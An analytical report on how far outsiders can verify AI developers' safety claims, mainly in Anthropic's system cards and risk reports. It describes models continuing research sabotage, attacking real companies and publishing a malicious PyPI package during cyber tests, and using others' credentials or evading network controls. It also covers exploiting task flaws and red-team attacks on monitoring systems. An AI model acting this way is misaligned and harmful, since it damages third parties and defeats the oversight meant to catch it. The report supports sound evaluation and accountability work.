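Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It was therefore about seven times as likely to continue as Mythos Preview, and about 14 times as likely as the Opus models. With the more precise figures that the institute gave in July, the ratios are 8 and 17. The Anthropic card from June describes the result very differently depending on the page:

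| Place in the card | Description |
|---|---|
| Executive summary, page 4 | No mention of the result; behavior overall is "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" |
| Alignment risk update, page 53 | Mythos 5 continued "at higher rates than prior models" |
| Key findings, page 100 | Mythos 5 will "more readily continue" such actions |
| The institute's report, page 130 | 14%, compared with 2% and 1% |

Anthropic had a reason to treat the result cautiously, since Mythos 5 had not chosen the first steps itself and might never be in such a situation in real use. The model also did not sabotage any research when it started from the beginning. The institute acknowledged these limits but still called the increase noteworthy. Its report mentions several ways the weakness could matter, for example if small misaligned actions escalate into larger ones.

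Both views are reasonable, but the phrase "more readily" could describe an increase from 2% to 3% or from 2% to 14%. A reader needs the figures to decide how much weight to give Anthropic's interpretation. When a summary describes a regression without a number, it helps to look for the test in the body of the card.

Milder wording can also remain after a review. Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the alignment part of the July card and judged that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft, but the published section on pilot use describes this behavior without giving a rate.

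### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's rating goes back to a practice report from October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from models deployed as of that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". In an April 2026 update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic added that the risk was higher than for previous models, and that it would have to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low. It used nearly the same wording for Opus 5:

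| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Practice report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Risk report | Very low |
| April 2026 | Update for Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026 | Card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Low" on page 3, "very low" on page 52 |
| July 24, 2026 | Card for Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
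| August 14, 2026 | Risk report | Low |
| September 1, 2026 | Card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests. It identified three incidents on July 24, the day the Opus 5 card was released, and disclosed them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

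All three happened in tests built by Irregular. Each model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model recognized that the system was real but continued.
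- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. On August 31, Anthropic said it believed the incidents also reflected two alignment problems: the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

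In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made the signs of a real environment clearer. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

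The first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed an incident because its AI-driven search overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In one, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

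The higher rating came between these disclosures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August risk report covers the period to July 15, so it formally ends before Anthropic discovered the incidents. But the risk report came out two weeks after the first disclosure, and in the September card Anthropic linked the higher rating to uncertainty that followed the incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the risk report also has sections on other reasons for concern, namely training directly on misaligned behavior and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. METR later agreed with "low" as its best guess.

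### What a reader could have known in July

On July 24, outside readers could not have learned of the incidents from the Opus 5 card. Anthropic had only just found them, and neither the card's risk verdict nor its alignment section mentions the search that was under way. Readers also couldn't have known how little Anthropic monitored tests run by its partners until August 31, when Anthropic explained that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. The July card hints at this by saying that the monitoring covers "some evaluation transcripts".

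A careful reader could still have found reasons to doubt the verdict. Anthropic based its rating of Opus 5 partly on its rating of Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes behavior much like that in the later incidents. In an audit session, Mythos 5 used another employee's credentials after calling this "ethically questionable" in its reasoning. During internal use, it got around a network restriction while acknowledging that this might count as evading security controls.

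The closest warning came from Andon Labs, which tested Fable 5 in a simulated vending business. The model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then tried it anyway. It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were only part of the simulation. A reader could have concluded that the model sometimes crossed limits it recognized and could treat a simulation as an excuse, but the card gave no basis for predicting that it would attack a real company.

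The incidents did not involve Opus 5, but later tests give some idea of how it might have behaved. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The July audit had therefore ranked Opus 5 and Mythos 5 correctly for this kind of situation, but its scores did not indicate a failure rate near 30%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their failure rate on real systems is still unknown.

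Anthropic acknowledges that nothing in its pre-release audits indicated misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets, but it has since added one. Anthropic also tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning after it acts. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. However, its new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behavior.

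## Which claims an outsider can check

Anthropic found its hacking incidents by searching its own test transcripts, which the public has never seen. Readers of the July card therefore had no way to test its verdict that alignment risk was very low. Anyone with a paid account can test some of the card's other claims.

### Four classes of claim

A claim is *open* if anyone can rerun the test on the released model. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public set of questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. Without more information, the right answer is "unknown". Opus 5 correctly answered all questions like this, and 81.6% of the questions that gave enough information for an answer. Anthropic used no system prompt and turned extended reasoning off,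 which customers can do too. MASK, another open test, measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. Anthropic used 904 prompts from the public set.

A claim is *partly repeatable* if the test is public but the result depends on something outsiders lack. For ExploitBench, Anthropic used the benchmark creators' harness and listed its changes, such as a time limit of 12 hours instead of 5. But it switched off the released model's safeguards, so a customer who repeated the test would partly be measuring those safeguards. Another example is LinuxArena, in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 5 succeeded less than 1% of the time, but Anthropic adapted a subset of the tasks and doesn't list them.

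Some evidence is available only to selected outsiders. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the unpublished sequences for the RNA test and graded the models' answers. For CyScenarioBench, Anthropic names the nine challenges it used, including "catfish" and "mutiny", but the security company Irregular keeps their content private. In both cases a company outside Anthropic could notice a wrong number, but the public has to trust that company to report it.

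The remaining claims are *developer only*. Anthropic publishes only part of its data on how much AI speeds up its research, citing competition. It estimated how often its classifiers block people looking for software flaws by sampling real customer traffic and having a language model grade it. Customers can see whether their own requests go through but can't calculate the overall rate.

These classes describe who has access to the evidence. A developer-only claim may well be true, and an open test may measure something unimportant.

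### A count of the Opus 5 card

The framework, cyber, safeguards, agent and alignment parts of the Opus 5 card have 53 headings that report test results or other evidence about the model. The count uses the lowest level of heading and leaves out introductions, descriptions of safeguards, discussions and conclusions. Four questions, asked in this order, assign each heading to a class:

1. Does the text point to a public test that a customer could run on the released model? If so, the heading is open.
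2. Does it point to a published test, but with a setup, choice of tasks or model version that customers can't get? If so, it is partly repeatable.
3. Does it name an outside organization that helped build the test, ran it or graded it? If so, it goes to selected outsiders.
4. If none of these applies, it is developer only.

| Part of the card | Open | Partly repeatable | Selected outsiders | Developer only | Total |
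|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cyber | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Safeguards | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Agents | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Alignment | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 11 | 35 | 53 |

About two thirds of the headings are developer only, and four (8%) are open: political even-handedness, the bias benchmark, factual accuracy and MASK. None of these four measures a dangerous capability. The framework part contains the verdicts behind the release, and the public could not repeat the work under any of its headings, even in part.

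Readers can check the count against the card. The partly repeatable headings are ExploitBench, ExploitGym and LinuxArena. Selected outsiders have evidence on:

- the three headings with biology tests
- the Firefox test, CyScenarioBench, the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests and the outside attempts to break the hacking safeguards
- the three prompt-injection headings that use Gray Swan's attacks or tools
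- the UK institute's alignment tests

Five assignments are doubtful:

- Anthropic built its OSS-Fuzz test from public software, so an outsider could make a similar test but not repeat this one. It counts as developer only.
- The capability index adapts a method from the research group Epoch AI, which has its own public index, but Anthropic's version uses internal scores. It also counts as developer only.
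- For SHADE-Arena, another test of hidden side tasks, the card doesn't say where the tasks come from or whether outsiders can get them. A reader who finds a public version could move it from developer only to partly repeatable.
- Anthropic developed the Firefox test in a collaboration with Mozilla, but doesn't say whether Mozilla saw the results. It counts under selected outsiders.
- Outside pilot users gave feedback on the model, but Anthropic names none of them, so a reader has nobody to ask. Their reports count as developer only.

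If the first three were reclassified as "partly repeatable" and the pilot reports as "selected outsiders", 31 headings (58%) would still be developer only. Seven alignment headings cover results from the same automated behavioral audit, and counting them as one gives 29 developer-only headings out of 47, or 62%.

The count also excludes evidence that Anthropic placed under other headings. For example, its comparison of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on a long protein-design project is in the biology conclusions. That experiment mattered more to the verdict than the automated tests did, and the card doesn't mention any outsider who saw it.

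### What studies of other documents found

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, describes similar limits in the June card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and concludes that outsiders can't independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test frameworks or grading methods, and others on large computing budgets or on settings that the public interface doesn't offer.

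The center found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It rated Anthropic more informative than either on comparisons with other models and on contamination, which happens when a model has seen test material during training. But it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some contamination details. Simula's *CAISS reports* lists the full study as "The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis".

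Simula's short summary states that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research, but leaves out that this figure comes from the test in which the sabotage had already begun.

Reported results sometimes lack the basic settings needed to rerun a test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models and checked whether each record included those settings. For most tests they looked for only two, the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Of 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, 202 lacked at least one of the two. Across the whole collection, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one of the settings they checked for.

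The GPT-5 figure is weak evidence about OpenAI's system card, because only 27 of the 213 results came from OpenAI. The collection also relies largely on automated imports, so it may omit settings that the original source reports. A fairer comparison covers 180 cases in which the developer and an outside organization both tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

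By this standard, even the open headings in the Opus 5 card fall short, because their descriptions omit the temperature and maximum length. A rerun might still come close to Anthropic's scores, but if it differed by a point or two, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had made a mistake or the settings were different.

Independent results are also rare and slow to appear. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that independent verification of frontier scores takes weeks to months after a release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than six weeks after Opus 5, so an outside check may arrive after customers have moved to a newer model.

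In an older comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how well developers describe their tests. They compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities that appeared only after the reports did. They call these spring 2025 reports, although they used a version of Google's report from late June.

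Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report. No report gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation or specified what result would have disproved its conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined figure suggests. The best-described test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-described test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

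Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which made the results hard to interpret. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest. They acknowledge that this comparison is flawed because the experts answered a harder version of one test than the model did.

These findings are more than a year old. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes the RNA test in much of the detail that STREAM recommends, including the eight attempts per model, the time and token limits, and the human participants. The card's biology pages still contain no sample question.

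### When a rerun gives a different number

OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images that Anthropic also uses. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. SecureBio's scores show a clear improvement from o1 to o3 that doesn't appear in OpenAI's.

Reed and colleagues trace the difference to the answer format. OpenAI asked the model to choose one correct answer, while SecureBio asked it to identify every correct answer, which is much harder. With five options, for example, a model that guesses at random picks a single correct answer 20% of the time but judges all five options correctly only about 3% of the time (1 in 2⁵). Both models may have scored near the maximum on the easier version, which would hide any improvement.

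Neither number was false. OpenAI had stated which format it used and had worked with an early version of the question set, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But a reader who concluded from the report that o3 was no better than o1 at virology would have been misled.

Opus 5 scored 0.59 on this test in July 2026, the same as o3 on the easier format, but the two scores may not be comparable either. Reed and colleagues list Anthropic's test of Opus 4 under the harder format, and Anthropic says it has changed the test only for technical compatibility. If so, Opus 5's score should be compared with o3's 44% on the harder format.

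Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of math problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations. These gaps probably come from differences in test setup, although the study's method ignores chance variation and can occasionally confuse two similar benchmarks.

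Safeguards are a newer cause of disagreement. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that most outside testers of Fable 5 used the programming interface, where requests that triggered a classifier were refused. Testers could count the refusal as a failure or send the task to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

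The choice can change a score considerably. Suppose the classifiers block 10% of the tasks in a test, Fable 5 solves 80% of the others, and Opus 4.8 can solve half of the blocked ones. The same model then has three possible scores:

| Treatment of blocked tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80% of the remaining tasks | 80% |
| Counted as failures | 0.9 × 80% | 72% |
| Sent to Opus 4.8 | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% | 77% |

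The first score comes closest to measuring Fable 5's own ability, although the blocked tasks may be harder than the rest. The third measures the performance a customer gets with the fallback switched on. If an outside score differs from Anthropic's by several points, the choice of scoring method may be the only reason.

### When the public can't use the model

A public test is little use to an outsider who can't run the model. When Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, most outsiders had no access to the model, so only Anthropic, its partners and the evaluators it had invited could check even the scores on public benchmarks. On the day of publication, the card in effect contained only claims that selected outsiders could check and claims that only Anthropic could check.

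Outsiders can also lose access to a model after its release. When Simula published its summary, nobody outside Anthropic could rerun any tests on Fable 5, because Anthropic had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using them. By late July, Anthropic again described Fable 5 as generally available.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses Mythos Preview as an example because Anthropic had disclosed so much about it. Anthropic had published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute had published its own evaluation. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the main safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk report and the capability results relied heavily on the company's internal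 methods.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that safety reporting for AI models reverses the usual practice in science, where more important claims need more open evidence. An ordinary result in image recognition comes with code and a fixed set of test images, while a claim that a model is safe enough to release often comes with only a summary. Their ranking of claims by reproducibility is partly a matter of judgment, but the count for the Opus 5 card fits it, since the open headings there are among the least important to the release.

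They want NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, to make authors list each safety claim about a frontier model. Authors would also state which version they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

| Level | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Full empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
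| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or safe to release |

The rule for restricted evidence is the most demanding. Anthropic bases its judgment that Opus 5 can't replace its researchers mainly on its staff's experience with the model. Under this rule, Anthropic could use that experience to support its judgment only if it let a panel examine the experience, for example through usage records and interviews.

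One objection is that companies would stop submitting such papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility of peer review and already share some material confidentially. If a company can't let even a confidential panel see its evidence, they argue, readers learn something about the claim. Another objection is that the panel could leak secrets or become too close to the companies. In response, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose fixed terms, access logs and a ban on reviewers who have worked with the authors in the past five years.

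A larger limit is that the rules would cover only papers submitted to the conference, not the system cards that companies publish themselves. The confidential panel would also start with at most five papers a year. The list of claims with the conditions of each test is the simplest part, and it may be the most useful for system cards. Developers could add it without revealing anything dangerous.

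### Checks that need only the text

A reader who can't run any tests can still check whether a card's conclusions follow from its results. Anthropic concluded that a version of Opus 5 without refusals was "well below" the capability needed to run an influence campaign on its own. This version scored 23.5 out of 32 in one simulated campaign and 26 in a second, where it beat every other model in the comparison. Anthropic doesn't say what score would mean that a model could run a campaign on its own, so the published scores don't establish the conclusion, which may rest on what the testers saw in the transcripts.

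In the DNA screening test, Opus 5 did not reach the threshold for low concern because it got past a screening method for only seven of the ten pathogens. A model that falls short of that threshold could still reach the one for high concern by getting past every method for a single pathogen. Readers can't tell from the text whether Opus 5 did this.

Readers can also find missing information by checking the arithmetic. To test its coding agent, Anthropic ran 61 malicious and 61 legitimate requests ten times each, or 610 runs of each kind. One failure in 610 gives a success rate of 99.84%. Anthropic reports 99.82% for Opus 5 on legitimate requests, which would fit one failure in about 541 to 571 runs. None of the other scores in that table matches a whole number of runs out of 610 either. Anthropic may have left out unfinished runs or weighted the results. The effect on the scores is probably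 small, but readers don't know how many runs the percentages cover.

A figure that looks wrong sometimes has a good explanation. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refused 0.17% of 300 harmless requests about elections, although a single refusal out of 300 would be 0.33%. The figure fits one refusal in 600. Anthropic explains earlier in the same section that it combines results with and without extended reasoning, so each request probably counts twice.

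Claims in the summary may also be stronger than the body supports. In the executive summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that monitoring found no "oversight evasion". In the body, Anthropic rules out only "long-horizon strategic oversight evasion", and in the same section it describes the model working around a check on code changes. In the summary of the cyber part, Anthropic mentions the UK institute's tests and then says that Opus 5 was behind Mythos 5 in testing, but the institute found the two models similar.

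Small slips can show where a developer reused text. In the section on political bias, one sentence still names Sonnet 5 as the model under test, although the results are for Opus 5. The slip is harmless, but it is a reason to check that reused descriptions still fit the test. Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the alignment part and found a handful of inconsistencies between the summary and the detailed sections, but Anthropic doesn't list them.

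A changelog shows what the developer got wrong. One day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. Ordinary readers could hardly have caught either error, because they had neither the transcripts nor the report. The changelog describes the changes without reproducing the old wording, so readers who plan to quote a card may want to save a copy of the version they used.

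Developers sometimes publish corrections only in later documents. The July 24 version of the Opus 5 card has no changelog. Anthropic replaced that card's "very low" risk rating in the August risk report and corrected its mislabeled prompt-injection results in the September card, which also includes the new rating. Before relying on an important number or verdict, a reader should look it up in the developer's later cards and risk reports.

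## What outside evaluators add, and on what terms

In the Opus 5 card, 11 of the 53 headings with evidence about the model depend on selected outsiders. Outside involvement makes a result more credible, but how much depends on what the developer let the outsiders see, do and publish. A statement that external testers agreed with the developer can be based on a few days of prompting the model or on months of work inside the company.

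### Questions that tell evaluations apart

| Question | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model did the evaluator get? | The released version | An early snapshot |
| Were the safeguards on? | Off for tests of capability, on for tests of protection | Refusals lower a capability score |
| How long did the evaluator have? | Long enough to improve the setup and read odd transcripts | A few days before launch |
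| Which internal data did the evaluator see? | The model's reasoning, monitoring logs, training records | Only the model's answers |
| Who chose the questions? | The evaluator | The developer |
| Who paid? | A funder that doesn't depend on the developer | The developer, which can hire someone else next time |
| Who could veto or redact the report? | Nobody, or the evaluator can disclose that material is missing | The developer, without readers knowing |

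Evaluators need time partly because a first result can be badly wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. An evaluator with no time to read the transcripts would have reported the higher figure.

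Who chooses the questions matters more when a test finds nothing than when it finds a problem. When the UK AI Security Institute tried to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, OpenAI supplied the list of malicious requests. The institute found a single method that got harmful answers across the list, which is a serious weakness no matter who wrote the requests. If it had found none, the result would have covered only the requests OpenAI had thought of.

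### From short tests to work inside the company

The most common kind of outside evaluation is a test that the developer summarizes in its card, such as the UK institute's work on Opus 5. The institute rated the model's hacking skills higher than Anthropic did. It also found that Opus 5 could usually recognize test data, which cast doubt on the institute's alignment results. A developer has little incentive to look for either finding. However, the institute ran its hacking tests on an earlier snapshot of the model, and most readers know its findings only through Anthropic's card.

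A government institute can also publish independently. The UK institute reported an incident in its hacking tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet assessed that incident when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The terms of outside testing are clearer for Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days and tested the model's research skills on five tasks. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

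METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not assess the model's alignment or set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's name in the Opus 5.5 card therefore doesn't mean that METR confirmed Anthropic's verdicts on those thresholds.

Some outside evaluators review the developer's methods or written argument instead of running their own tests. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It had retrained the models itself to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few outside organizations could repeat that work, so OpenAI showed outside reviewers its methods and results and asked for recommendations. It changed some of its experiments in response. It also published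 which recommendations it had adopted and, unusually, which it had rejected and why.

A review can also change the developer's argument. After METR criticized the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic planned to revise it. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

The deepest evaluations give outsiders access similar to that of the company's own staff. The main example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

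Some projects give outside evaluators more than a short test but less than the kind of access staff have. METR's *Updates* lists two attempts to defeat the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and also found several. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a model could not have found such weaknesses.

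### METR's review of October 20

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low". Two months later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the argument behind the new rating.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the draft. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in wording and some improvements in method.

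METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. As of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. But METR gave a different weight to the reasons. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.
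- Monitoring and other protections would probably prevent much of the harm from other misalignment.

METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a consideration like those in the first claim, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic would need better evidence for the other claims just to keep the same rating.

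METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The second doubt limits how much anyone can learn from the rating, because a method that often misses a high risk will often rate it "low". Suppose, as an invented example, that the methods produce a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the risk was low would move only to 60%.

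The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. They led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could not have reached that conclusion, which is a good argument for having outsiders read the full text even when they can't run tests.

The August risk report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, nine days before Opus 5 was released. METR's agreement is therefore relevant to the verdict in the Opus 5 card, but METR did not review that verdict directly.

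### Anthropic's new terms

Jurkovic and colleagues began their review under the old arrangement and expected the terms to change for later work. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced the new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company began giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments.

Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and space in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. But Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

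METR says it reserves the right to disclose that a company has redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Such disclosures make redactions less likely to mislead, although readers still can't check the missing evidence.

The first reports under these terms came out on November 5. One of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers a different section of the same August report, so it can be compared with the October review:

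| | October 20 review | November 5 review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | Automated AI research |
| Material | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Veto, and redaction of any part | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose |
| METR's view of the risk | Low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

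METR was able to publish its finding that a threshold may have been crossed, which was awkward for a company that had to decide whether its own threshold applied. One case can't show that the new terms always protect such findings. A reader also can't tell how much the additional data changed METR's views, because the two reviews concern different risks.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early discussions with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models and are independent, meaning they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

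Accenture's independence is open to question. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture's evaluators directly to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so it has a second business relationship to protect. Anthropic says that money from a pooled fund or a government would be better, but that neither source exists yet.

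### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms for outside assessors, who run their own tests, review OpenAI's methods, and try the model on tasks from their own fields. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some of them early snapshots of the model and access to its reasoning. Those who tested hacking and biology could use versions with and without safeguards.

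OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline. This compensation never depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It describes this review as a check for confidential information and factual accuracy.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI attached to the post are broader than that description. One clause requires the assessor to get written approval before publishing anything based on its work, and it lists no grounds for refusal. Results from an unreleased model or snapshot count as OpenAI's confidential information, even after OpenAI has released another version of the model. The agreement's terms are also confidential, so an assessor may need permission to tell readers about them.

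Under the looser terms of another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't cover noncommercial research on OpenAI's publicly released version. An assessor with that clause could repeat its tests after launch and publish the new results. The excerpts are only illustrations, so a reader can't assume that any particular assessor had either clause.

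The right to approve publications matters most when a developer engages several assessors. If a model is unsafe and each of three independent assessors has a 30% chance of mistakenly writing a favorable report, the chance of at least one favorable report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A developer that approved only favorable reports would then have an outside endorsement of an unsafe model to publish about two times in three. OpenAI gives no sign of choosing reports this way, and outsiders have published critical findings about its models. Still, a card would be easier to trust if the developer listed every assessor it had engaged, including those whose work it did not publish.

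### Proposals for better reporting and wider access

OpenAI's playbook recommends that an outside report describe the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to get the model's best performance, and the checks for problems such as cheating or leaked answers. If a score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator should call it a lower bound. These rules are useful for judging the test itself, but they don't cover who paid, who chose the evaluator, or who could change the report's text.

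*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short, standard account of the circumstances of an evaluation, which would fill that gap. Each card would cover who the auditors were, the scope, the methods, the access they had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. METR's opening notes on scope, access and redactions already cover part of what an audit card would include.

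A second proposal concerns access itself. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues separate access to the model, information about the model, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers | Minimal |
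| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also gets partial access to the model's inner workings | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the model's internals in full | Comprehensive |

The main benefit of wider access is fewer false negatives, meaning tests that miss a dangerous ability. An evaluator who can retrain a model, for example, may bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. Some evaluations don't fit the access levels well. For example, METR's October reviewers had a detailed confidential report but did not rely on direct access to a model.

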